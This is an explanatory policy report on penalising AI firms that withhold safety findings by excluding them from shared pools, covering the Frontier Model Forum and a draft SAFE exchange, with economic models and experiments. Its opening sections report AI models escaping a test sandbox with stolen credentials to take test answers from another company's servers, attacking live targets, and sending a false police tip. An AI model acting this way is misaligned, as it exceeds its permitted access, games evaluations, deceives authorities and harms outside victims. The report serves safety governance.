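# Exclusion from shared safety information as a penalty for AI firms that withhold their findings

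## What do AI firms pool about safety, and what would exclusion take away?

A safety finding is anything a firm learns about how an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails, comes under attack or could do harm. Staff at AI firms find prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, or notice that a new model could help someone make a weapon. Sometimes they discover that an agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, has done something nobody asked for. Safety findings also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Since 2025 some firms have begun to put their findings into pools, which are collections of information or tools that several firms contribute to and that members can use.

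A firm in a safety-information pool can read what other members share while withholding its own findings. One proposed penalty is exclusion, in which the pool removes some or all of that firm's access. How much this would hurt the firm depends on what it was getting from the pool.

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 show how one firm's finding can matter to its rivals. On 21 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a similar failure. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership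 tops 120* (2026), three of Anthropic's models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, and one attack spread to a real cybersecurity company's infrastructure.

The technical causes differed, but both firms had relied on a test environment that was not sealed. Any other developer that tests its models for hacking ability had reason to check its own test environment.

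If OpenAI's engineers had caught the weakness a month earlier, before any model got out, Hugging Face would have had nothing to notice. OpenAI could have repaired its sandbox and kept the whole benefit for itself. Warning Anthropic and Google would have helped it little and hurt it somewhat.

A company that shares a candid account of a failure takes a legal risk, because the account sets out what went wrong, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that these details are as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. Disclosure can also bring bad publicity. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and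 the police criticised the company for the delay. Sharing also helps competitors, who get for free what the finder paid to learn. Staff at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both OpenAI and Anthropic belong, wrote in the policy brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

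The law does little to make firms disclose such a finding. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, describes what happened after the Hugging Face break-in. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. If even an incident with an outside victim can escape these requirements, a weakness that a firm finds and fixes internally will probably stay private unless the firm chooses to disclose it.

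### Free-riding, public goods and club goods

An example with invented numbers shows why each firm can gain by withholding its findings even when all would be better off sharing. Six firms make one safety finding each. A finding is worth 1 to every other firm that hears of it, and the finder loses 2 by sharing it. If all six share, each gains 5 from the others' findings and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. If nobody shares, each gets 0. But a firm that withholds while the other five share gets the full 5. Whatever the others do, a firm is better off by 2 if it withholds, so if every firm looks only to its own interest, each gets 0 instead of 3.

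Economists call the silent firm a free rider because it uses what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. The numbers omit some incentives to share. A disaster at one AI company may bring lawsuits and regulation on the whole industry, so a firm has some selfish interest in its rivals' safety. This reduces what a firm really loses by sharing, though perhaps not to zero.

Exclusion can work against free-riding only if a pool's members can keep others out. Economists use this condition to distinguish public goods from club goods. Many people can use a public good, such as street lighting, at once, and nobody can practically stop anyone else from using it. One member's use of a club good also leaves as much for the others, but its owners can shut out non-members, as the owners of a cinema or a subscription database do.

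Safety information is non-rival, as public goods and club goods both are, which means that one firm's use of it leaves no less for others. When Google's engineers learn of a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to bypass its safeguards, Microsoft's engineers can still use the same information, though each extra reader adds some risk of a leak to attackers. Whether anyone can be excluded depends on how the finder shares it. A firm that publishes a jailbreak on its website makes it a public good. If the firm instead sends the same text to five named companies under a confidentiality agreement, the text is a club good until somebody publishes or leaks it.

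Anthropic published several of the vulnerabilities it found in its jailbreak research, and the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at other firms, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A company outside the Forum could still read the publication, but it missed the direct notice and any head start or extra detail that came with it. The Forum has not described either.

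Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed pilot, proposes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that AI safety pools follow the model of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots report their own mistakes. The individual reports stay confidential, but the database and the safety bulletins drawn from it are open to every pilot. Accascina wants the same default for AI, with only narrow, time-limited exceptions, because developers outside the pool will otherwise keep making mistakes that members already understand. However, a pool that publishes its lessons promptly has little left to withhold from firms that contribute nothing, so exclusion would be a weak penalty for them.

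### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's brief of 12 May 2026 lists the same six, with Google represented by its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The list does not include other well-known developers such as xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

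The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in frontier models, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. The second is threats: who is trying to break into or manipulate frontier models, how, and what traces they leave. The third is capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, or acting autonomously.

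Some of these categories are riskier for a firm to share than others. A report about a group of outside hackers embarrasses nobody and does the sender little harm. Reporting a jailbreak is more delicate, because it shows that the sender's own safeguards failed. Reporting a capability of concern tells the sender's closest competitors what its newest model can do, possibly before the model is on sale.

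Limits on use are meant to reduce that last drawback. The Forum lists nine purposes for which a firm may use the information it receives, including improving threat detection, preparing its response to incidents, strengthening its defences against known attacks, running safety evaluations, conducting safety research and looking for the same weakness in its own systems. Most of these uses are explicitly restricted to safety and security. A firm that learns of a rival's new hacking capability may therefore test its own models for it, but may not use the information to build a stronger product.

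Safety uses will sometimes be hard to separate from commercial ones. Recipients may use shared findings to inform the safe development of models, including by generating artificial training data that closes known safety gaps. Such training can also make a model more reliable and so easier to sell. The Forum's brief contains no procedure for checking how a recipient uses a finding internally, so a sender has to rely on the agreement and on trust.

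In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that member firms had shared information of the kinds their agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, meaning requests in biology or cybersecurity that might come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning an attack. In May it added that the arrangement's first year had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms.

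There is little reason to doubt that the firms shared useful material. But the Forum has released no count of findings, no example of a fix that a shared finding made possible, and no breakdown by company. Its description would fit six firms contributing equally, or two contributing nearly everything while the other four mostly read what was shared. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether free-riding inside the Forum is common or absent.

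The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with frontier developers that are not members, though it had named none by May 2026. It also wants to use the exchange to share safety tools. In February it discussed sharing artefacts that would benefit the wider field but are too sensitive to release publicly, and in May it discussed using its infrastructure to develop, host and distribute a broader range of tools and resources. Its stated aim is to raise safety knowledge across the whole industry. Cutting firms off would be in tension with that aim, although sensitive tools would need some kind of controlled access anyway.

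The Forum's public documents do not address members who do not share, and they describe the agreement as voluntary. The May 2026 brief calls information sharing reciprocal, with parties both contributing to shared knowledge and benefiting from it, but it is describing how such schemes typically work and sets no condition. A contribution rule, by contrast, would make a member's access depend on what it shares.

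The signed agreement itself is not public, and this leaves the questions that matter most for exclusion without an answer:

- whether a member must contribute anything at all to keep its access
- whether anyone keeps a record of who has contributed what
- whether the Forum can suspend a member from the exchange, and who would decide
- whether every member receives every finding, or a sender can choose its recipients

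If senders choose who receives their information, members could already exclude a rival that shares little by leaving it off the distribution list, without any rule or announcement.

The Forum has explained publicly how it tries to reduce the drawbacks of sharing for firms. It keeps the categories of information narrow so that findings go to the people working on that problem. It has built legal and technical arrangements to protect confidentiality and intellectual property and to comply with antitrust law. It also warns governments against designing sharing schemes in which taking part triggers a duty to report to regulators, because companies would then "rationally limit what they share". The Forum therefore expects firms to hold findings back when the drawbacks of sharing grow, but it has not said publicly that it would act against a member that did so.

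### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

The other scheme is newer and more demanding on paper. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source security tools for AI, launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. It had grown from roughly two dozen members to more than 120 by 4 August, when it put forward a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published the draft as a request for comments. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the drafters. Hugging Face had just suffered the kind of incident that the exchange would study.

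SAFE is open to more kinds of organisation than the Forum. The Forum's members are all developers, firms that build AI models. SAFE also invites deployers, which use models in products or services, as well as cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Many firms are both developers and deployers. Government agencies could take part as observers but would have no control.

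Under the draft, members would agree to disclose any incident in which an AI system gets into or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, or breaches confidential information, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. They would also have to report certain near misses, and any case in which an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator has begun to suspect that the activity is unauthorised. Neither the company's intentions nor a belief that the environment was simulated would excuse a member from reporting. That clause closely fits the July cases, which began as tests.

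Members would also have to preserve evidence, including the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, the software tools it called and the credentials it held. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, compared this record to an aircraft's flight recorder. The timetable below combines the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive reported.

| Time limit | What a SAFE member would do |
| --- | --- |
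| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send a first confidential report to SAFE |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative constraints allow |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

SAFE would analyse the confidential reports, look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls against them. It might also publish reusable tests, detection rules, model configurations and guidance on responding to incidents.

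The published accounts describe no penalty for a member that ignores these duties. The Linux Foundation presents the exchange as a way to learn from failures "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement". Neither its summary nor the reports in Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, which cover the draft's terms in some detail, include anything about suspending a member that misses a deadline or conceals an incident. SAFE also offers no formal safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a firm that reports a problem promptly and candidly. NASA's aviation system, on which the drafters modelled SAFE, does give pilots limited immunity for inadvertent violations if they report promptly.

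The alliance is counting instead on the habits of cybersecurity, where companies already trade information about attackers. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. His account is encouraging but limited evidence, because NVIDIA led the drafting and no member had yet had to file an embarrassing report when he spoke.

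When the draft appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance, and no rule inside SAFE could discipline a company that never joined. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused the incidents behind the proposal, and the two companies presumably hold some of the findings that members would most like to see. All three companies are planning their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Amazon and Microsoft take part in both the Forum and the alliance.

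The draft seems to have progressed little since August. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists SAFE as its current request for comments. On 14 September the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the alliance had become part of the foundation. No adopted version of SAFE appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the exchange should still count as a proposal.

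### Warnings, accumulated knowledge and tools

The two schemes offer, or plan to offer, three different benefits. Losing each one would affect a firm differently, so "access to the pool" is too broad a term for working out what exclusion would do.

Warnings are notices of a specific, current problem, such as a working jailbreak or a group trying to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Their value depends on timing. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a firm that is warned about it can start blocking it the same day. A firm outside the pool finds out when attackers use the jailbreak against its models or somebody publishes it, so the firm and its customers lose a few days or weeks of protection.

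Many firms already don't receive such warnings. Longpre and Appel (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that outside researchers who find a flaw in one company's model often tell only that company, although other firms' systems have the same flaw. Other researchers tell nobody, because they lack legal protection or a place to send the report. Longpre and Appel propose a coordination centre that would send each report to every affected company. The more complete such a public service became, the less a firm would lose by being excluded from a private pool.

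SAFE would send two kinds of warning, and a contribution rule would have to treat them differently. One goes to the victims of an incident, such as a company whose servers an agent has entered. The other goes to members when a particular control keeps failing across the membership. Only the second looks like a privilege of membership. It would be perverse to leave a company unaware of a break-in on its own servers because it had withheld findings.

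Accumulated knowledge is what analysts learn from many pooled cases together. A company can dismiss one strange event as a fluke, but Hoefer argues that with a few hundred, analysts can see which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which behaviours look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm. Near misses are especially useful because they show what repeatedly comes close to going wrong.

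A firm would struggle to reproduce this archive alone. A very large developer sees many of its own agents' failures, but it cannot tell from them which also occur in other firms' systems. SAFE's rules on evidence would make the archive more detailed than a collection of press statements, since an analyst could follow what an agent did step by step. Accascina, in the CircleID article, calls the accumulated evidence the system's most valuable asset and expects it to keep compounding for participants.

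Exclusion takes this benefit away slowly. A former member keeps the lessons it has already absorbed, so it loses almost nothing on the first day. Its disadvantage grows as the remaining members add lessons it cannot see. A company racing to release its next model might take that less seriously than one that plans a year or two ahead. The archives are also young. The Forum's exchange dates from 2025, and SAFE is a draft with no archive.

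Tools are things a firm can use directly, such as test suites, datasets, filters and monitoring software. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists several dozen from the alliance. NVIDIA contributes Garak, which scans language models for weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data leaks, and OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can see and do. Microsoft contributes PyRIT, a toolkit for running automated test attacks on AI systems. Uber has released key parts of the system it uses to reconstruct what its agents did. That system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

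Nearly all of this software is open source, so the alliance cannot penalise a firm by cutting off access to it. For example, the French developer Mistral released a safety filter called Shieldstral under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. OpenAI could download the filter without joining the alliance, and a member that hid all its incidents could keep using it. The alliance chose openness because it believes defenders should be able to inspect and adapt the tools they rely on, and it would have to abandon that view to start excluding firms from its tools.

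One of the Forum's planned tools, a dataset of dangerous biology prompts with notes on how a model should respond to each, would help any developer test its safeguards, but it would also help someone trying to get past them. The Forum therefore has a security reason to control who receives such material, apart from any wish to reward contributors. Its ability to withdraw access later depends on how it delivers the tool. A firm that has downloaded a dataset keeps its copy and loses only the updates. If the Forum hosts a test on its own servers and members send their models' answers there for scoring, it can end a member's access immediately.

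## When is the threat of exclusion enough to make a firm share?

The economic theory of exclusion began with shared facilities such as swimming pools and golf clubs. Until the 1960s, economists had mostly studied private goods, such as sandwiches, which one person uses up, and purely public goods, such as national defence. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, Buchanan (1965) studied the many goods in between. For example, a family that can't afford its own swimming pool may be able to share one, and Buchanan wanted to know how many people should share it.

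Each new member of a swimming club helps to pay for the pool, which lowers everyone's dues, but also makes the pool more crowded. The club should keep admitting people until the saving from one more member no longer makes up for the extra crowding.

Suppose a pool costs $1,200 a year, the members split the bill equally, and each additional swimmer costs every member $6 a year in crowding. (All the numbers in this section are invented.) With 13 members, the dues are about $92.30 each. A fourteenth member lowers them by about $6.60, slightly more than the $6 lost to crowding. A fifteenth would save each member only about $5.70, so for a pool this size the club does best to stop at 14. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains that members have to choose the size of the pool and the membership together, because each depends on the other.

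A club must also be able to keep out free-riders. Anyone who wants to use a club's pool then has to pay, and anyone who thinks the dues are too high can stay away. According to *James Buchanan* (Marciano, 2021), Buchanan devised the theory of clubs because he wanted people to pay for shared goods according to what they were willing to give, without a planner deciding for them.

### Why information is different

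If the crowding cost in the example falls to zero, the club never has a reason to stop admitting members, because even the five-hundredth lowers everyone's dues. Buchanan wrote that for a purely public good the "all-inclusive club remains too small," meaning that any group of finite size is too small.

Safety information is close to this case because it is non-rival. Expelling a member who won't pay frees up space in a swimming club, but expelling a firm from a safety pool frees up nothing for the other members, and the firm loses information it could have used without leaving them any less. The pool can gain only if the expulsion gives that firm or others a stronger incentive to share.

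Economists disagree about whether to call such a pool a club. Sandler (2013), in *Buchanan clubs*, reserves the term "club good" for goods that get crowded. Pay-per-view television doesn't qualify, because one more viewer costs nothing, so shutting that viewer out is wasteful. Marciano uses a wider definition that doesn't require crowding, but exclusion is just as wasteful under that definition. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* points out that new technology or a new law can make a good excludable without changing what it is worth to people. A private supplier will still provide too little of it.

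The case for accepting some waste is that people may otherwise contribute almost nothing. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, studied a large population in which each person privately knows how much a public good is worth to them. If nobody can be kept out, everyone has a reason to understate that value and let others pay. With exclusion, a person who claims not to want the good can lose access to it. Norman found that this makes it possible, under some conditions, to provide a significant amount of the good even in a large economy, and that a fixed fee for access comes close to the best available arrangement.

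A fee still keeps out some firms that could be let in without harming the others. If access costs 5, a firm that would gain only 3 from it stays away. The supplier accepts this lost benefit because firms that gain 10 now have to pay.

Firms in a safety pool share their findings in return for access to everyone else's. This is much harder to enforce than a monetary fee, because the pool cannot easily tell whether a firm has a finding to share. A firm can therefore withhold findings for a while and keep its access. Whether it does so depends on what it saves by withholding and what it risks.

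### The firm's choice

Take a firm that belongs to a pool and makes one safety finding in each period, say every three months. It has to decide whether to share each one. Five quantities matter:

- v, the pool value, is what access is worth to the firm in one period.
- c, the sharing cost, is what the firm loses by sharing a finding.
- p, the detection probability, is the chance that the pool discovers that the firm withheld a finding.
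- w, the outside option, is what the firm can get in one period without the pool, by building, buying or finding a substitute.
- δ (delta), the discount factor, is how much the firm values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 10 next period is worth 9 today.

If the firm withholds a finding, it saves c at once, but with probability p the pool finds out and permanently excludes the firm from the next period on.

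A firm that stays in the pool and shares gets v − c in every period. A firm outside gets w. Exclusion therefore costs the firm v − c − w per period, starting next period and never ending. To find what that is worth today, multiply it by δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Since the firm suffers this loss only with probability p, it will share if

c ≤ pδ(v − c − w) / (1 − δ)

The cost c appears on the right as well because a firm outside the pool no longer has to share, which makes exclusion a little less painful. To get c by itself, multiply both sides by 1 − δ and move every term with c to the left:

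c(1 − δ + δp) ≤ δp(v − w)

Dividing by the bracket, which is the same as 1 − δ(1 − p), gives the sharing condition:

c ≤ δp(v − w) / (1 − δ(1 − p))

This condition comes from comparing sharing with withholding a single finding and then going back to sharing. The same condition applies to a firm that plans to withhold every time, because if withholding once does not benefit the firm, doing so repeatedly does not either.

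The firm will accept a higher sharing cost if it loses more by leaving the pool, if the pool is more likely to catch it, and if it cares more about the future. The table shows the highest cost it will accept when v is 10.

| Outside option (w) | Detection probability (p) | Discount factor (δ) | Highest sharing cost the firm accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
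| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A good substitute weakens the threat far more than poor detection does. When p drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the firm still accepts a cost of up to 2.8, because a firm that keeps withholding risks detection every period, and the pool catches it after ten periods on average. When w rises from 4 to 9, the firm accepts only 0.8. Better detection can't make up for this, since the firm would accept no more than 0.9 even if the pool caught every lapse.

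That ceiling exists because membership is voluntary. Fraser and Hollander (1990), in *On Membership in Clubs*, complained that earlier theorists had stressed this but not built it properly into their models. In their model, people join only if they are better off inside, and the last person to join is indifferent. In a safety pool, a firm therefore stays and shares only if the cost of sharing, c, is no more than v − w.

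In Fraser and Hollander's main case, the richer households join the club and the poorer ones stay out. A safety pool could easily lose its richest members first, because a rich developer with a large research staff is likely to have the best substitute for the shared information.

Their model also has a case in which a higher fee attracts more members, because existing members visit less often and the club becomes less crowded. A safety pool doesn't get crowded, but a stricter contribution rule could also attract more members. It raises c for every member, but it also raises v, since each member receives more from the others.

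The discount factor δ reflects a firm's doubts about the pool's survival as well as its impatience. A firm that doubts the pool will exist in two years should give less weight to its future benefits, and that doubt is reasonable for now with a draft scheme like SAFE. If δ is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the firm in the table's first row accepts a cost of up to 2.0 instead of 4.9. Discounting also weakens the threat of losing a pool's accumulated knowledge, because that loss builds up slowly. With δ at 0.9, a loss that begins five periods later than another of the same size counts for only 59% as much.

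The condition can be adapted to a firm that occasionally makes a finding that is much more damaging to share than the rest. Suppose the firm's ordinary findings cost 1 to share, and that v, w, p and δ are as in the first row. Exclusion would cost the firm 5 per period, which is worth 45 today. Since the pool has a 50% chance of catching it, the firm would share a single exceptional finding that cost up to 22.5. This limit rises as ordinary findings become less costly to share, which is a good reason to keep that cost low, as the Frontier Model Forum tries to do with its narrow categories and confidentiality rules. But this only helps if the pool is just as likely to discover an exceptional finding as an ordinary one, and a firm will probably hide the exceptional one more carefully.

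### Why a small pool is a weak threat

So far v has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how many other firms share. A firm loses little by being excluded from a nearly empty pool.

In the earlier example, each of the six firms makes one finding per period, which is worth 1 to every other firm and costs 2 to share. If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, a firm will accept a cost of up to 0.82(v − w) under the sharing condition. If an excluded firm has no substitute, w is 0. When three others share, v is 3 and the firm will accept a cost of up to 2.5, so it shares. When only two others share, v is 2 and the most it will accept is 1.6, so it withholds.

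The pool can therefore settle with all six firms sharing or with none. If four firms are sharing, each of them sees three others sharing and continues, and the remaining two have reason to join. If three are sharing, each sees only two others and stops. With the same costs and the same penalty, the outcome depends on how many firms share at the start and what they expect of one another.

A substitute for the pool makes sharing fragile. If an excluded firm can get 2 per period elsewhere, a member keeps sharing only when all five others do, so if one firm drops out, the rest stop sharing too.

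Sasaki and Uchida (2012), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, found a similar tipping point in a different kind of model. Players can contribute to a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally among the group. Some players, the excluders, also pay a cost to shut out free-riders. Over time, people copy whichever strategy earns more. If exclusion is expensive, cooperation takes over only when there are enough excluders at the start, and otherwise it dies out. But if exclusion is reliable and cheap enough, it can spread even when almost everyone starts as a free-rider.

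That second result doesn't apply to safety pools. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, members share a pot, so turning a free-rider away leaves more for everyone else, and the excluder may come out ahead immediately. A firm that shuts a rival out of a database gets no more information than it had before. A lone contributor therefore gains nothing by excluding others, and nothing in the model would lead other firms to copy it.

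A new pool therefore needs another way to get past the tipping point. A founder or a government could, for example, put in valuable material at the start. If the six-firm pool opened with material worth 3 per period to each member, and an excluded firm had no substitute, the threat of exclusion would be enough to make a firm share from the first day, even if it expected nobody else to.

The founder would have to keep that material inside the pool. Anything that outsiders can also use, such as the Open Secure AI Alliance's open-source tools, adds equally to v and w, so the two increases cancel out.

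Recruiting more firms can weaken each member's reason to share. Marciano describes Buchanan's argument that people in a small group adapt to one another, and each knows that the others will notice and respond to what he or she does. In a large group, each person takes everyone else's behaviour as given, and free-riding becomes the sensible choice. The alliance has far more potential contributors than the Forum, but each member has less reason to think that withholding its findings will change what the others do. A large pool therefore depends more on formal rules and on someone to enforce them.

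A stable pool isn't necessarily a good one. *Fear of exclusion* (Joshi, 2024) models identical people who form and leave clubs over time and agree on the best size for a club. If they are patient, they may still settle permanently into clubs of the wrong size, because they doubt that a club of the best size would last and worry that joining one would lose them their place in the better of the clubs that do last. Safety pools don't get crowded as Joshi's clubs do, but AI firms could get stuck in much the same way if each stayed in a small pool for fear of losing its place there while a broader pool struggled to start.

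### Will the members carry out the threat?

The sharing condition assumes that the pool will exclude any firm it catches withholding findings. But the other members gain nothing directly from excluding a firm, whereas a swimming club that expels someone frees a lane. They also lose any findings the firm was still sharing.

Suppose a developer shares nine of its ten safety findings and withholds the most embarrassing one. If the other members of the pool discover this, they can keep the developer in and get nine findings, or exclude it and get none. The developer can expect them to prefer nine, so the threat of exclusion will not make it share the tenth.

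The problem is worst in a fragile pool. In the six-firm example, if an excluded firm can get 2 elsewhere, the pool survives only if all six share. If one firm withholds a finding, is caught and promises to share from now on, the other five would do better to accept the promise than to expel the firm. Expelling it would leave each of them with four partners, too few to keep any of them sharing, and all six firms know this from the start.

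*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) begins with a parable about the threat of exclusion. The members of a tribe get more meat per head when more of them hunt. One man, Uurguu, stays home. When the others complain, he says that he will hunt tomorrow and that expelling him would leave less meat for everyone. They expel him even though he is right about the meat.

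Hirshleifer and Rasmusen use a game with many rounds to explain why that can be rational. At the start of each round, any member can vote to expel any other, and one vote keeps that member out for the round. The remaining members then choose whether to cooperate. Everyone follows a strategy called Banishment, which is to cooperate and to expel anyone who did not cooperate in the previous round or who failed to vote against an offender.

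Nobody cooperates in the last round, since no punishment can follow. A larger group is then no better than a smaller one, so the members lose nothing by expelling an offender, and the threat is believable. Players cooperate in the round before because they fear missing the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Expelling a member in an earlier round does hurt the group, but a member who shields an offender faces expulsion too. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that the strategy also works when the game has no last round.

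The result depends on assumptions that a safety pool may not meet. Players must prefer being in the group even when nobody in it cooperates. A pool with a long archive might satisfy that, but the AI schemes are too young to have one. Voting to expel someone must also cost nothing, but a real pool that expels a large company might have to defend itself in court.

Still, an AI pool could adopt the rule against shielding offenders, so that a member that passed shared findings to an excluded firm could lose its own access. Without a rule of this kind, each member has a reason to leave enforcement to others. Sasaki and Uchida found that when players have to give up some of their payoff to detect free-riding, cooperators who don't police others do better than those who do, and cooperation based on exclusion becomes unstable. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions*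 (2022) models excluders who give up some of their payoff to monitor the whole group over many rounds. The round in which they expel free-riders is crucial because it determines how much the free-riders have gained by then.

Repeated dealings can make the threat believable even without a rule against shielding. In the six-firm example where an excluded firm has no substitute, each firm gains 3 per period if all six share. If five expel the sixth and go on sharing, each of the five gains 2. Keeping the offender is therefore better if it doesn't change what the others do. But if the others conclude that withholding is never punished, they may all stop sharing and get 0. With these numbers, the members should expel the offender if they think there is more than a one in three chance that keeping it would end the sharing.

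Members could easily talk themselves out of excluding a firm, though, especially if it is the largest contributor. A pool can avoid debating each case by fixing the penalty in advance. The membership contract could set a suspension for each kind of lapse and give the decision to an outside reviewer who gains nothing from the offender's findings. Access could also end automatically unless a firm files a report every quarter, so that members would have to vote to let an offender back in. This would catch a firm that stopped reporting, but a firm could meet the requirement by filing trivial findings.

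A believable threat can also enforce a bad rule. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example with six players and two rounds, in which each player would earn 200 if everyone did what was best for the group. Fear of expulsion keeps them following a harmful custom in the first round, and each ends up with 125. A safety pool could similarly use exclusion to stop its members from publishing findings that outsiders need.

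### Excluding a firm for good or for a while

The sharing condition also assumes that exclusion is permanent. This is the harshest version of the penalty, but *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that it can be self-defeating when the group depends on victims to report offenders.

In Ali and Miller's simplest example, Ann, Bob and Carol work together in pairs, and nobody sees what the other two do. If Ann cheats Bob, he is supposed to tell Carol, and both then permanently refuse to work with Ann. But once Ann is gone, Bob has less to lose by cheating Carol, because he no longer has a partnership with Ann to protect. If he told Carol about Ann, she would realize this and rely on him less. So Bob does better to say nothing and cheat Carol while she still trusts him as before. They prove that because of this temptation, permanent ostracism achieves no more than each pair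 could achieve alone.

If the group eventually lets Ann back in, Bob has a future partnership with her to protect, so he has a reason to tell the truth. Ali and Miller show that temporary exclusion does strictly better than permanent exclusion if the players are patient enough or the group is large enough.

A safety pool could face a similar problem. A firm might be the only one to notice that a rival had hidden a jailbreak, because the same attackers had used it on both companies' models. If the firm reported the rival, it would lose whatever the rival would have shared later, and that loss is largest when exclusion is permanent. A central record should help, because in Ali and Miller's model permanent exclusion works again if everyone can see who dealt with whom and when, and can verify what happened.

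Temporary exclusion is a weaker threat than permanent exclusion, but it can keep most of the deterrent. In the first row of the table, a firm facing permanent exclusion accepts a sharing cost of up to 4.9. If the pool instead readmits offenders after a fixed time, the firm counts its losses only over that time. It then accepts a cost of up to 3.9 if exclusion lasts five periods, and up to 1.9 if it lasts one. A pool that readmits offenders after five periods therefore loses about a fifth of its deterrent, but it gets their findings again.

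## Does the threat of exclusion raise contributions in experiments?

Economists have tested the threat of exclusion on students in computer laboratories, using small sums of real money. Their experiments show whether people contribute more under the threat and whether the other group members carry it out when doing so costs them something.

### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use a public goods game. In each round, every player gets some money and divides it between a private account and a group account. The experimenter increases the group account and splits it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing.

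In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) gave 16 players 10 experimental dollars each. Players could keep each dollar or put it in a group account, which paid 20 cents per dollar to each of the 16 players, or $3.20 in all. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns $32. If nobody contributes, each earns $10. But a player who keeps the $10 while the other 15 contribute everything earns $40, and the others earn $30 each. Since a contributor gets back only 20 cents on the dollar, a player who cares only about money contributes nothing.

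Real players give more than that at first. In the four groups that played this game with no way to act against free-riders, players contributed 67% of their money in the first round, 31% in the third, and 8% in the fifteenth and last. Economists have seen the same decline in many other public goods experiments.

### Letting members vote someone out

Cinyabuguma and colleagues then added a vote. After every round but the last, the players saw what each member had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player moved to a second group for the rest of the game. Members of the second group played the same game with only $5 a round each and no votes. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, about one real cent.

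The experiment had 128 subjects in eight groups of 16. Four groups played first without expulsion and then with it, and the other four played the expulsion game twice. When the first four switched to the expulsion game, contributions started at 83%, before anyone had been expelled, and rose to almost 98% by round 12. The other four groups reached 100% for several rounds of their second expulsion game.

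On average, the groups expelled fewer than three of their 16 members. Many low contributors saw votes building up against them and raised their contributions in time to avoid expulsion. Average earnings, including those of expelled players, were higher in every expulsion game than in any game without expulsion.

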